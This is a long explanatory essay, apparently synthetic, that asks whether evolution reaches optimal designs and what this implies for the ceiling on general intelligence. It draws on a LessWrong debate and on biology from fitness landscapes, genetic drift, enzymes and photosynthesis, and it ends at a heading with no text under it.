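# Evolutionary inefficiency and the upper bound on general intelligence

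## The question and the terms it needs

Evolution has produced eyes, wings and brains without any plan, and its products often fall short of what physics allows. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) infer that the human brain also falls short, and therefore that minds far more intelligent than any human are possible. Others think evolution comes close to the best design its materials permit, including in the brain, which would leave much less room for intelligence above the human level. The dispute draws on biophysics, zoology, robotics and psychology, and much of it depends on what each side means by "best".

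Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI and neuroscience, stated the second view plainly in a comment about the vertebrate retina on the forum LessWrong. The retina is a stock example of bad design because its light-sensitive cells sit behind the nerve cells that serve them. Cannell answered that evolution reliably arrives at Pareto-optimal designs, which cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. He said that cells operate close to the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information at a given temperature, and that eyes operate at optical and quantum limits, down to detecting single photons. He added that the brain also comes close to several physical limits and is probably not far from Pareto-optimal among designs of its kind.

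In *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?*, Noosphere89 (2022) put Cannell's comment up for debate but paraphrased it as the stronger claim that biology gets within one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of a global maximum, the best of all possible designs. In much of the thread that followed, people attacked this stronger claim while Cannell defended his original one.

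Charlie Steiner pointed out that no animal extracts energy from its food by nuclear fusion, which by his estimate leaves animals about eleven orders of magnitude short of the best use of matter. He added that brains use neither quantum computing nor reversible computing, which avoids erasing information and so is not bound by the Landauer limit. Brains are therefore also very far from the global optimum, though Steiner allowed that living cells might never be able to use either method. Cannell replied that fusion was irrelevant to his three examples, and that a cell-sized machine made of common elements may be unable to use it. Both can be right, because Steiner measured against the best that any arrangement of matter could do, and Cannell against the best that a cell could do. A user named Shmi gave the more everyday example that no land animal ever evolved the wheel, even on steppes where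 rolling works better than walking.

### The argument in four premises

The best-known opponent of Cannell's view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In his dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he dismisses as wildly implausible the idea that the brain is about as efficient as a general intelligence can be. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* summarises Yudkowsky's position as the view that hardware and software both have enormous room for improvement, and that an AI that improved itself would end up far beyond human brains. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, presents a more cautious version. It describes evolution as a blind search process and allows for another four to ten orders of magnitude beyond the efficiency of human learning, from better training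 data and algorithms combined.

Pared down, the argument has four premises:

1. Evolved designs fall far short of physical limits.
2. The human brain is no exception.
3. Better designs would therefore be more capable.
4. Gains on single tasks add up to general intelligence.

The conclusion is that the upper limit of general intelligence lies far above the human level. The LessWrong thread dealt almost entirely with the first two premises. The argument moves from how well a design uses its resources, to what a system can do, to how wide a range of tasks it can handle, and each of these subjects needs its own terms.

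### What "optimal" can mean for a light bulb

An *efficiency* is performance per unit of energy, mass, space or time. An incandescent bulb, for example, gives about 15 lumens per watt of electricity (the lumen is a unit of light weighted by the sensitivity of the human eye). One object has many efficiencies, and a bulb that does well per watt may do badly per gram. Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* lists six kinds for the brain, from operations per joule to the number of observations it takes to learn something.

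A lamp that turned all its power into green light, at the wavelength where the eye is most sensitive, would give 683 lumens per watt. This is a *physical limit*, a bound that the laws of physics set on the performance of any design. The *gap to the limit* is the ratio of the limit to the observed performance. For a lamp that gives 15 lumens per watt, the gap is 683 divided by 15, or about 46, which is 1.7 orders of magnitude. Both the limit and the gap depend on what one wants from the lamp. For decent white light, the limit drops to roughly 300 lumens per watt and the gap to about 20.

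If the light has to come from hot tungsten, the metal's melting point of about 3,400 °C limits the bulb's efficiency. A hotter filament gives off more of its energy as visible light, and just below the melting point tungsten yields about 50 lumens per watt. This is a *practical limit*, the best performance attainable under stated restrictions such as given materials, size and temperature. An ordinary bulb gives about a third as much light per watt.

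Nobody would buy the 50-lumen bulb, because its filament would fail almost at once. A hotter tungsten filament evaporates faster and breaks sooner, so a manufacturer has to trade light output against lifespan. The *Pareto front* is the set of designs that nobody can improve on one measure without making them worse on another. A bulb that gives 15 lumens per watt for 1,000 hours can be on the front, and so can a dimmer one that lasts 5,000 hours. A badly wound bulb that gives 12 lumens per watt for 1,000 hours is not on the front, because the first bulb gives more light per watt and lasts just as long.

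Choosing among the designs on the front requires a goal, such as the cheapest light over ten years, including replacement bulbs. For that goal the 1,000-hour bulb may be a *local optimum*, a design that no small change improves. A slightly hotter filament adds more to the cost of replacements than it saves in electricity, and a slightly cooler one adds more to the electricity bill than it saves on bulbs. A quite different design may still be far better. An LED lamp gives well over 100 lumens per watt and lasts many times longer than the filament, but no series of small adjustments to coil, gas and glass turns a filament into a semiconductor. The bulb was therefore never the *global optimum*, the best of all possible designs for a stated goal, and the LED may not be either.

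The same bulb can therefore be locally optimal and on the Pareto front for tungsten filaments, yet still be a factor of 46 from the physical limit. Steiner eventually made a similar point about cells. He was willing to grant that particular cell functions are near a local optimum with respect to small changes in DNA. But no small change would enable a digestive tract to get energy from nuclear fusion.

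Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* gives a definition of Pareto optimality close to the one above, in which no key variable can improve without making some other important variable worse. His examples are heavier cars, which are safer but burn more fuel, and larger wings, which give more lift but more drag at speed. Whether a design is Pareto optimal depends on which variables someone counts as "key" or "important", and a longer list makes it easier to get onto the front. The badly wound bulb, for example, gets back on if manufacturing cost is counted and the bulb is a cent cheaper to make. A claim of Pareto optimality that doesn't list the variables is therefore hard to refute and not very informative.

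Biologists can do better than that when they choose their measures first. DirectedEvolution, a user in the thread, described a study of bacterial shapes that scored simulated cells on swimming, sensing chemicals and the resources needed to build the cell. All but two of the species examined had shapes that couldn't be improved on one measure without doing worse on another.

Cannell also made a slip in the other direction in his comment when he wrote that cells work close to the Landauer limit and "thus" are Pareto-optimal. A design can be close to a limit on one measure without being Pareto-optimal. For example, a lamp that reached the full 683 lumens per watt but broke every week would not be Pareto-optimal if an otherwise identical lamp lasted a decade.

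The same confusion can arise over a single number. Yudkowsky has written that the brain uses roughly half a million times the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires for its computation at body temperature. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* distinguishes two readings of this claim. The first is that the brain is that far from what a hypothetical, fully reversible computer could achieve. Cannell accepts this, but remarks that a car is also far from the speed of light and is not a poor means of transport for that reason. He denies the second reading, that someone could build a machine as intelligent as the brain that uses about a millionth of the energy, without ridiculous sacrifices in size or speed.

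### From efficiency to general intelligence

*Capability* is what a system can do, regardless of the resources it uses. A hundred filament bulbs outshine one LED lamp, but they use far more power. A more efficient lamp makes a room brighter only if its owner uses the saved power for more light. The third premise needs a similar condition. In the thread under Noosphere89's question, an anonymous user argued that even if nothing could outperform the brain at 20 watts, a machine might be able to use a gigawatt on a harder problem, which a brain cannot do.

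*Fitness*, in biology, is expected reproductive success. A firefly's lantern raises its fitness by attracting mates, but a brighter lantern that needed more food or drew more predators could lower it. *Task-specific fitness* is how well a system does the one task for which it was selected, trained or built. The firefly's lantern may be excellent for courtship but useless as a reading light. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) calls the mismatch between what selection favours and what people want "value discordance". It gives the example of a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could convert a BMW into a device for collecting rain. DirectedEvolution put a version of this point to Cannell, saying that the natural question about artificial cells is whether one could make, for example, biodiesel more efficiently than an engineered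 bacterium does. Cannell answered that human uses were irrelevant because his claim concerned only biological goals. His position is consistent, but it narrows what the claim can imply for technology.

*Transfer* is better performance on one task that results from selection or training on another. A lamp improved for reading will probably also be better for threading a needle, but it may be worse for other jobs. Farmers have long kept chicks warm under filament lamps, for example, and LEDs do this badly because they waste much less power as heat. The fourth premise requires either that transfer is common or that there are a great many separate improvements.

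*General intelligence* is capability across many different tasks, including tasks the system has not met before. It is easily confused with the *g factor*, a statistical factor that accounts for positive correlations between people's scores on different cognitive tests. The g factor describes how people differ. If everyone had the same scores, there would be no correlations and therefore no g factor, but people could still be generally intelligent.

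Last, the *ceiling of general intelligence* is the highest general intelligence possible under stated restrictions on physics, resources and tasks, so it depends on which restrictions are chosen. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports research suggesting that more neurons, or faster traffic between them, would soon run into physical limits, because neurons communicate by noisy chemical exchanges. Forethought puts almost no restriction on resources and, at the upper extreme, counts all the energy that the sun emits. The two could both be correct, since the first concerns only brains made of neurons and the second does not.

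### Four yardsticks

Judging whether an organ is good or bad requires comparing it with something. Four comparisons are in use, and they support different conclusions.

The physical limit is the strictest. If an eye comes within a factor of two of a physical limit on some measure, no eye or camera, of any material, can do more than twice as well. A large gap is much weaker evidence, since there may be no design that can close it. The essayist Gwern, whom Noosphere89 quotes at length, complains that bounds from fundamental physics are mostly vacuous. A kilogram of matter could in principle perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, but we can infer almost nothing from this about what anyone can build.

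The practical limit is usually more informative, but it is easier to misuse. In the thread, DirectedEvolution noted that splitting one molecule of ATP, which carries chemical energy around the cell, releases almost thirty times the Landauer limit, which seems to leave an order of magnitude for improvement. Cannell answered that the bare limit applies to unreliable operations, and that reliable ones need roughly the energy one ATP provides. Counting only reliable operations removes most of the gap. That restriction is sensible here, but adding enough restrictions can make any design count as the best possible, so it helps to state them in advance. *Investments in photoreceptors compete with investments in optics to determine eye design*, for example, examines how an eye should divide its space between optics and receptors to encode the most information. An eye that matches the prediction is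 well proportioned, but a different kind of eye might still see better.

When a machine beats an animal on some measure, it proves that better performance than the animal's is possible, although evolution may have had no route to the machine's design. If an animal beats every machine, that shows only that engineers have not caught up, and both the animal and the best machine may be far from any limit. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that commissioned work on the computing power of the brain, uses the analogy of a bridge. If the only bridge across a river contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough for a bridge, but we can't tell from that bridge how many fewer would do.

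Machine and organism also have to be doing the same job, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. Steven Byrnes claimed in the thread that plants are at least an order of magnitude worse than human technology at turning sunlight into chemical energy. He took a 39%-efficient solar cell, wired it to electrolysis equipment at 95%, and so got about 37%, against a peak of 4 to 5% for plants. Cannell replied with a chain of figures for photosynthesis:

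| Where the count stops | Efficiency of the plant | Advantage of the 37% machine |
|---|---|---|
| ATP and NADPH, the cell's own fuels | up to 28% | 1.3 times |
| Sugar | 9.2% | 4 times |
| Harvestable biomass | 3–6% | 6 to 12 times |

Byrnes's order-of-magnitude gap holds only in the bottom row, and Cannell's near-parity only in the top one. DirectedEvolution doubted that comparing a plant's ATP with grid electricity meant much, which seems fair. None of the rows is wrong, so anyone who quotes a gap between plants and solar cells should say which row it comes from.

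The remaining yardstick is the best other species. If one animal does a job better than another, the limits of living tissue and natural selection evidently don't explain the gap, though differences in body size, diet or way of life may. As proof that trees fall short of the maximum, a user named ChristianKl cited poplars that grew faster after a company gave them genes from pumpkins and green algae. Another user, lc, wondered whether the algae had just reached a different local optimum. Faster growth in a company's trees is also not the same as higher fitness in a forest. The best species doesn't mark an upper limit either, since every species may have missed the same improvement, just as no land animal evolved wheels. Humans have the highest general intelligence of any known species, so other animals can show at most that the human brain falls short on particular tasks.

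## Why natural selection stops short of the best design

Natural selection improves designs only by making random genetic mutations more common when their bearers leave more offspring. This process involves no comparison with the best possible design, so it can stop well short of it. How far short it stops varies considerably with the obstacle to further improvement.

### Steps that each have to pay

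In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright compared evolution to a walk over hilly country. In his *fitness landscape*, every possible set of genes has a location, a single mutation leads from one location to the next, and altitude stands for fitness. Selection moves a population uphill. Computer scientists call this *local search*. The search can start anywhere, moves repeatedly to a better neighbour, and stops when no neighbour is better. The stopping point is a local optimum, which may be a poor one.

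Suppose two mutations together raise fitness by 10%, but the first alone lowers it by 2% and the second alone by 1%. An engineer would make both changes at once, but selection usually removes each mutation before the other appears. Many kinds of population cannot cross such a *fitness valley*, according to *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (2019).

Real fitness landscapes have valleys. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) reproduces a map of four mutations in an enzyme of the malaria parasite. The sixteen possible combinations include two peaks, so a parasite on the lower peak has to become less fit before it can reach the higher one. A similar map for a bacterium has only one peak. *Reciprocal Sign Epistasis between Frequently Experimentally Evolved Adaptive Mutations* (2011) reports a valley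 between mutations that often spread in laboratory populations. Each mutation is helpful alone but harmful when the other is present.

A population may be able to get around the valley. In one of Kaznatcheev's examples, a third mutation opens an uphill route, and the population then loses that mutation. A genome with thousands of genes could offer many such detours, but nobody knows how many. Half of the twelve mapping studies that Kaznatcheev cites covered only four or five genetic positions.

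Selection also acts only on present fitness, so it can reduce a population's ability to adapt later. Most mutations are harmful, so a lineage that mutates less does better in the short run. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (2008) reports that, on rugged fitness landscapes, this short-term advantage tends to push the mutation rate below the level that is best for long-term adaptation.

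### What a body inherits and how it grows

The recurrent laryngeal nerve connects the brain to the voice box. It runs down the neck into the chest, loops around a large artery near the heart and climbs back up. According to McGill University, the detour is about 10 cm in humans, and the nerve is close to 5 metres long in large giraffes. In *Supersaurus*, a dinosaur whose neck was an estimated 14 metres long, the nerve cells were presumably more than 28 metres long.

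The route was direct in fish, which have no neck. In the embryos of all four-limbed animals, the nerve still forms early, beside the arteries and before the neck lengthens. As necks grew longer over the generations, the artery stayed near the heart and the nerve lengthened. Each extra centimetre did very little harm. Moving the nerve to the other side of the artery would mean rearranging the embryo at a stage when most changes damage many other parts of the body.

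The giraffe's nerve is good evidence that early design features persist, but not that they do much harm. A signal travelling at 50 metres per second covers 5 metres in a tenth of a second, a delay that giraffes evidently tolerate. If the detour had been very harmful, selection for a different route or shorter necks would have been much stronger.

An animal also has to grow from a single cell, out of what it eats, at temperatures that living tissue can stand, so it cannot smelt steel or fire a ceramic. It has to stay alive while it grows, whereas a car does not have to run while it is being built. A crab that outgrows its shell, for example, has to shed it and is soft and easy to eat until the new one hardens.

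Growth also helps to explain why no land animal has wheels. Blood vessels and nerves can't run from the body into a wheel that turns freely on its axle. Wheels do exist at the molecular scale, where neither is needed. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, counts three separate inventions of a freely rotating wheel, including the bacterial flagellum and the enzyme that makes ATP. A grown body can therefore be much more restricted than a cell's machinery, and a factory-built machine avoids most of these restrictions.

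### Trade-offs and rivals

If a bird lays too many eggs, it has too little food for each chick and raises fewer young. Selection therefore favors a clutch smaller than the bird's body could produce. An animal can be well designed overall even if many of its traits fall short of their own maximum. Engineers may still be able to improve those traits where they want something other than fitness. Bostrom and colleagues call this mismatch between what people want and what selection favors "value discordance."

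Competition makes it harder to say which design is best. A tree in a forest needs a tall trunk mainly because its neighbours have tall trunks. If all the trees were short, they would catch the same sunlight with less wood, but any taller mutant would shade the others and spread, so selection produces a forest of wastefully tall trees. Metz (2008) found that selection maximises a quantity such as the rate of population growth only if organisms and their environment affect each other in a particularly simple way.

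### The drift barrier

A helpful mutation can also disappear by chance, for example if its first carrier drowns before breeding. This is part of *genetic drift*, random change in how common a gene variant is, which is strongest in small populations. Biologists measure its strength by the *effective population size*, Ne, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. Ne is usually well below the actual headcount.

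In a diploid population, whose members carry two copies of each gene, selection cannot reliably favour an improvement whose advantage s is below about 1/(2Ne), where Ne is the effective population size. An s of 0.01 means 1% more offspring. For an Ne of 10,000, a common long-term estimate for humans, the threshold is 0.00005, or five extra offspring per 100,000. *GTDrift*, a database of drift and genome characteristics, uses 1/Ne instead, which is twice as high. The difference hardly matters, since the effect of selection changes gradually around both values.

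A standard approximation shows how gradual the change is. In a population of N individuals, with N equal to Ne, the chance that a new mutation spreads to everyone is

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

A neutral mutation, which has no effect on fitness, starts as one copy among 20,000 and so has a 1 in 20,000 chance of spreading to the whole population. The table gives the chances for helpful and harmful mutations as multiples of this.

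| Size of the advantage or cost | Helpful mutation | Harmful mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.00005 (the threshold) | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.0005 | 20 | practically zero |

At the threshold, a harmful mutation still spreads about a third as often as a neutral one. There are usually many more ways to make a good design slightly worse than slightly better, so these small losses can cancel the small gains. The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch proposed that traits therefore stop improving when the next improvement is too small for selection to favour, a limit biologists call the *drift barrier*.

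Lynch applied the idea to mutation rates. A gene variant that causes a few extra mutations per generation does so little harm that selection in a small population can't remove it. Larger populations should therefore copy their DNA more accurately, and broadly they do. According to *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (2026), rates per generation differ by two to three orders of magnitude between vertebrates and single-celled eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), which have far larger populations. *Wanted* (2026), a paper on random variation in biological traits, cites an r² of about 0.8 across cellular life, meaning population size statistically accounts for about 80% of the variation in mutation rates. The theory explains differences among vertebrates less well, partly because their effective population sizes differ much less.

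In the genetic code, several three-letter "words" of DNA can specify the same building block of a protein, and cells translate some of these words more efficiently than others. As *Half a Century of Controversy* (2024) recounts, bacteria and yeasts with large populations favour particular words in their most active genes, which suggests that selection has finely tuned their translation machinery. In large vertebrates, the choice of words depends mainly on the surrounding DNA.

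The single-celled organisms *Paramecium* and *Tetrahymena* have the largest effective populations estimated for any eukaryote, at 90 to 280 million. With an Ne of 100 million, the threshold is 0.000000005, ten thousand times lower than in the human example. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* (2022) links these large populations to the fast growth of ciliates, the group that includes both organisms. Ciliates grow up to nearly ten times faster than several other kinds of single-celled organism of the same size. Population size may not be the whole reason, though, and the paper calls for tests in other groups.

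The improvements that drift blocks are each tiny, but they can add up. A thousand missed improvements worth 0.00004 each would come to about 4% of fitness. Drift can also make comparisons between species misleading. *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection* (2025) shows that differences in Ne alone can give species different average traits even when selection on them is identical. Larger animals tend to have smaller populations, so a trait may vary with body size even if selection favors the same value in large and small animals.

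### How long an improvement takes

Even an improvement well above the drift barrier takes time to spread. Yudkowsky uses a standard approximation, in which a mutation that does spread reaches the whole population in about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size, s is the mutation's advantage, and ln is the natural logarithm. A 3% advantage takes about 768 generations in a population of 100,000 and only 875 in one five times as large. The strength of the advantage matters much more than population size. A 1% advantage in a population of a million takes 2,763 generations, or about 69,000 years for humans at 25 years per generation.

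Most helpful mutations die out before they spread through the population. A new mutation with a fitness advantage of s has only about a 2s chance of spreading, or 6% for a 3% advantage. Yudkowsky assumes a population of a million and one copying error per hundred million DNA letters, so a particular mutation appears about once in a hundred generations. Since each appearance has a 6% chance of success, the average wait for a mutation that spreads is roughly 1,700 generations. Spreading then takes about 920 more.

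Complex adaptations take even longer, because some mutations are useful only after others. Suppose mutation B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that already have mutation A. When only 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is about 0.1%. B is therefore unlikely to spread until A is common. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a programmer, who can design a mechanism of a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

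The comparison is fair for parts that depend on each other, but the formula doesn't limit the total rate of improvement. Many independent mutations can spread at once, and sexual reproduction combines them in the same animals. Yudkowsky also acknowledged in a comment on his essay that B would come under significant selection once half the population had A. The speed limit matters most for recent traits and for animals that have long generations and changing surroundings.

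### When even the nearest peak is out of reach

Wright assumed that selection would easily carry a species to the nearest peak and that the difficulty was getting from there to a higher one. Kaznatcheev doubts that selection always reaches even the nearest peak. In a 2019 paper in the journal *Genetics*, he argued that computational complexity, the number of steps needed to solve a problem, is an ultimate constraint on evolution. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* describes this constraint as turning "the mountain into a maze" on some landscapes.

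In the 2013 paper that sets out the mathematics, Kaznatcheev assumes that the fitness landscape stays the same while the population evolves, and that an organism's fitness doesn't depend on what other organisms do. Under these assumptions he analyses the worst case, so he proves that hard landscapes exist but doesn't estimate how common they are.

The landscapes come from a standard model with n genes, each with two variants. Each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own variant and those of K other genes. If K is 0, every gene has a best variant regardless of the others, and no climb takes more than n steps. If K is 2, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path takes at least 2^(cn) steps, where c is a positive constant. This number grows exponentially with n, so no population could ever complete the climb if n is large.

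This result covers any process that moves only by single, fitness-raising mutations. Kaznatcheev extends it to sexual reproduction, drift and larger jumps by assuming that some local search problems have no fast solution. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

A climb can be long even when there is only one peak. For example, if three genes each have two variants, 0 and 1, fitness could rise in the order 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Each genotype differs from the next by one mutation, and 100 is the only peak. A population at 000 could reach it in one step by changing the first gene, but if other mutations come first, it may pass through all eight genotypes and take seven steps. Computer scientists call this pattern a Klee–Minty cube. With 20 genes, its longest climb has 1,048,575 steps, although a route of at most 20 steps always exists.

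A population that takes random uphill steps won't necessarily follow the longest route. Kaznatcheev therefore uses an existing theorem about other single-peaked landscapes, where the number of steps such a population needs to reach the peak almost certainly grows faster than any fixed power of n. These landscapes also have a short route to the peak from every starting point, but the population is very unlikely to find it.

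Kaznatcheev cites evidence from laboratory populations of the bacterium *E. coli* that were still gaining fitness after more than 50,000 generations in constant conditions. This suggests that a fitness peak isn't always close, but it is weak evidence of how high the peak is. The gains in such experiments shrink over time, so a population could have an enormous number of steps left and very little fitness left to gain. Kaznatcheev's theorems concern the number of steps, not the difference in fitness between a population and an optimum.

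Natural landscapes may also be easier to climb than the worst case. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Vazquez Alferez, 2024) describes a large class of landscapes on which random uphill steps reach the peak quickly. Roughly, the genes on these landscapes can be ordered so that the best variant of each gene depends only on the genes before it, much as B depended on A in Yudkowsky's example. Yet on some of the same landscapes, always taking the largest available improvement can require exponentially many steps. Existing experimental maps are too small to show which kind of landscape real genomes mostly have.

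### Can anyone test whether evolution optimises?

Many biologists study animals as if selection had already found the best design. In an *optimality model*, the biologist lists an animal's options, states what the animal gains from each, works out the best one and compares it with what the animal does. Geoff Parker's well-known model, for example, predicts how long male dung flies mate. A longer mating fertilises more eggs, with diminishing returns, but leaves less time to find the next female. The model predicted 41 minutes, and the flies took about 36.

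John Maynard Smith, who brought game theory into evolutionary biology, defended optimisation models in the 1970s. In his view, biologists use them to test ideas about what an animal can do and what it gains. They don't test whether selection optimises, because they assume this from the start. If a prediction fails, some of their ideas about the animal are probably wrong, and finding out which teaches us something about it.

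In *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of splitting organisms into separate traits and making up an adaptive story for each. If one story failed, another could replace it. Trade-offs were the only accepted reason for imperfection, so even a poor design counted as a product of adaptation. Gould and Lewontin thought this made the main assumption, that selection had shaped each trait, impossible to test. The spandrels of the title are the tapering spaces between the arches under the domes of St Mark's in Venice. They are an unavoidable result of resting a dome on arches, though their mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect wanted the spaces for them.

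Maynard Smith defends optimality models well as research tools, but he concedes that they assume selection optimises. A successful model is therefore weak evidence that it does. The evidence is stronger if the biologist measures the constraints beforehand and predicts a number that could easily have been wrong. The dung fly model does quite well by that standard. The flies differ from the predicted time by 12%, and probably lose much less than 12% of their potential offspring, because payoffs change slowly near an optimum. Explaining the five-minute difference with a new, unmeasured constraint would be just what Gould and Lewontin complained about. As with the model of eye design, even a perfect match would not be evidence about designs outside the model.

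### Where to expect a small gap and where a large one

The gap to the practical limit should be small where a large population has faced the same strong demand for a very long time, and where improvements help separately or in a workable order. Microbes often meet these conditions, and so do the basic parts of cells that animals inherited from single-celled ancestors. Selection can even work within days, as it does when the immune system refines its antibodies. The cells that make them mutate the antibody genes about a million times faster than usual, and the process typically ends after six to eight changes. Kaznatcheev warns that nobody has checked whether the result is a true peak, and that evolution has probably shaped this system to make good variants easy to find.

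Larger gaps are likely where populations are small, generations are long, the trait is recent or the demands on it keep changing. They are also likely where an improvement needs several changes at once, or a change to something the embryo builds early. If a better design needs metal, high temperatures or a wheel large enough to ride on, the gap to the physical limit can be huge even though the animal is close to the best a grown body can do.

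Under these conditions, selection can bring some parts of an organ closer to the best design than others. Nerve cells have been under selection for more than half a billion years, in many lineages with large populations. The enlarged human brain is a few million years old at most and evolved in a small population with long generations. Its cells may therefore be much closer to their practical limit than their arrangement is.

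## How near cells, senses and organs come to their limits

If large populations and long, steady selection bring designs close to their limits, the basic machinery of cells should be among the best in biology. Biologists have calculated limits for several parts of it and measured how close each part comes. The gaps range from almost nothing to a factor of 100,000.

### Enzymes and the speed of diffusion

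Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. An enzyme can act on a molecule only after the two collide, and molecules in water come together by diffusion, their random jostling. Diffusion therefore limits how fast an enzyme can work when the molecules it acts on are scarce.

An enzyme's turnover number, kcat, is how many reactions one molecule of it completes per second when it has as much raw material as it can handle. Its KM is the concentration of raw material at which it works at half that speed. When raw material is scarce, the reaction rate depends on the ratio kcat/KM, which cannot exceed the rate at which the enzyme and its raw material collide.

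The collision rate follows from diffusion. If molecules with diffusion coefficient D react whenever they touch a sphere of radius R, the sphere captures them at a rate of 4πDR times their concentration. For a small molecule in water and a sphere one nanometre in radius, this gives a maximum kcat/KM of just under 10^10 per molar per second. Only a small patch of an enzyme's surface does the chemistry, so realistic limits are often lower, and published values for the limit run from 10^8 to 10^10.

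Triosephosphate isomerase, an enzyme that helps cells break down sugar, works almost at this limit. *The moderately efficient enzyme* (Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues, 2011) collected published values for several thousand enzymes and found an average kcat/KM of only about 10^5, which is 1,000 to 100,000 times below the limit, depending on which limit one uses. The average enzyme completes about ten reactions per second, and about 60% of enzymes complete between 1 and 100 (BioNumbers, *Median turnover number for the entire data set of enzymes*).

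*Conserved interfaces mediate multiple protein–protein interactions in a prokaryotic metabolon* simulates a chain of ten enzymes and approximates the spread of Bar-Even's values with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 10^5 with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If that is about right, only 2% of enzymes come within a factor of ten of even the lowest limit, 10^8.

Some of the gap must come from chemistry, since certain reactions are much harder to speed up than others, and nobody has worked out the practical limit for each. But much of it seems to exist because faster enzymes would have brought little benefit. In a chain of reactions, a faster enzyme adds almost nothing to the output if another step is the bottleneck. *Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts* suggests that organisms mostly had no need for faster enzymes, which is also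 why engineers can often improve on natural ones.

Labourel and Rajon, in *Resource uptake and the evolution of moderately efficient enzymes*, modelled organisms that compete for resources. In their model, selection for a more efficient enzyme is strong up to a certain level of efficiency, after which further improvement barely affects fitness. Random drift can then undo small gains, as the drift barrier predicts. A cell can therefore have an enzyme a thousand times slower than physics allows and still gain almost nothing from a faster one.

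### Photosynthesis

In *What is the maximum efficiency with which photosynthesis can convert solar energy into biomass?* (2008), Zhu, Long and Ort calculated a limit for plants by subtracting each unavoidable loss in turn. The table shows their calculation at 30 °C for C3 plants, which include wheat, rice and soybeans.

| Where the energy goes | Share of the sunlight |
|---|---|
| Light of wavelengths the plant cannot use | 51.3% |
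| Light that leaves reflect or let through | 4.9% |
| Heat lost as pigments pass the energy on | 6.6% |
| Cost of making sugar | 24.6% |
| Photorespiration, the recycling of a faulty product | 6.1% |
| The plant's own respiration | 1.9% |
| Left over as biomass | 4.6% |

C4 plants, such as maize and sugar cane, concentrate carbon dioxide inside their leaves. This uses extra energy but avoids most photorespiration, and their limit is 6.0%. The best harvests over a full growing season reached 2.4% for C3 crops and 3.7% for C4 crops, below their limits by factors of 1.9 and 1.6, and ordinary fields do considerably worse.

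These are practical limits, because Zhu, Long and Ort assume the plant's existing pigments and chemical pathways. Thermodynamics would allow a device to turn more than 85% of sunlight into useful energy, about 35 times what the best C3 crop achieves.

### Rubisco

The most disputed loss in the energy budget is photorespiration, which wastes almost half the energy stored in new sugar. It starts with Rubisco, the enzyme that attaches carbon dioxide to a sugar and through which nearly all carbon enters living things. In plants, each active site of the enzyme processes only about three molecules of carbon dioxide per second. Rubisco also often attaches oxygen instead, and the plant then spends energy and loses carbon recycling the product. The enzyme evolved when the air contained very little oxygen, so this reaction originally wasted very little energy or carbon.

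Rubisco has had billions of years and enormous populations in which to improve, and most life depends on it. Tcherkez, Farquhar and Andrews (2006) argued that it has improved about as much as it can, in a paper titled *Despite slow catalysis and confused substrate specificity, all ribulose bisphosphate carboxylases may be nearly perfectly optimized*. Carbon dioxide and oxygen are both small molecules with few features for an enzyme to bind to. Rubisco can favour carbon dioxide only at the moment when the molecule joins the sugar, and it does so best if its shape at that moment closely fits the resulting compound. But the closer the fit, the more tightly Rubisco holds the compound and the longer it takes to split it into the final product, so a more selective Rubisco is slower.

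Comparisons between species seemed to confirm a trade-off between speed and accuracy, since Rubiscos that made fewer mistakes tended to be slower. If the trade-off is real, even a slow and error-prone Rubisco could be on the Pareto front.

Bouvier and colleagues (2021) objected that related species resemble each other through common descent, so they are not independent evidence. In their paper, *Rubisco adaptation is more limited by phylogenetic constraint than by catalytic trade-off*, correcting for shared ancestry weakens all the trade-offs. The strongest, between an enzyme's speed and how readily it binds carbon dioxide, comes to about 21 to 37%, and most others are under 9%. Bouvier and colleagues concluded that ancestry had held Rubisco back more than all the trade-offs combined. Tcherkez and Farquhar replied that relatives may also have similar enzymes because they photosynthesise under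 similar conditions.

Both sides rely on Rubiscos that already exist, so neither can tell what an untried one might do. Researchers can look for new ones by *directed evolution*, in which they mutate a gene, keep the variants that do best and repeat. In *In vivo directed evolution of an ultrafast RuBisCO from a semianaerobic environment imparts oxygen resistance* (2025), McDonald and colleagues started with a very fast Rubisco from bacteria that live almost without oxygen. After six rounds, their best mutation made the enzyme 25% more efficient in ordinary air.

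In the low oxygen where these bacteria live, however, the mutant enzymes were about 16% less efficient than the original, so wild bacteria would probably lose the mutations. The experiment made Rubisco better suited to a different environment and gives little reason to think the original was badly adapted to its own.

### Better crops and wild plants

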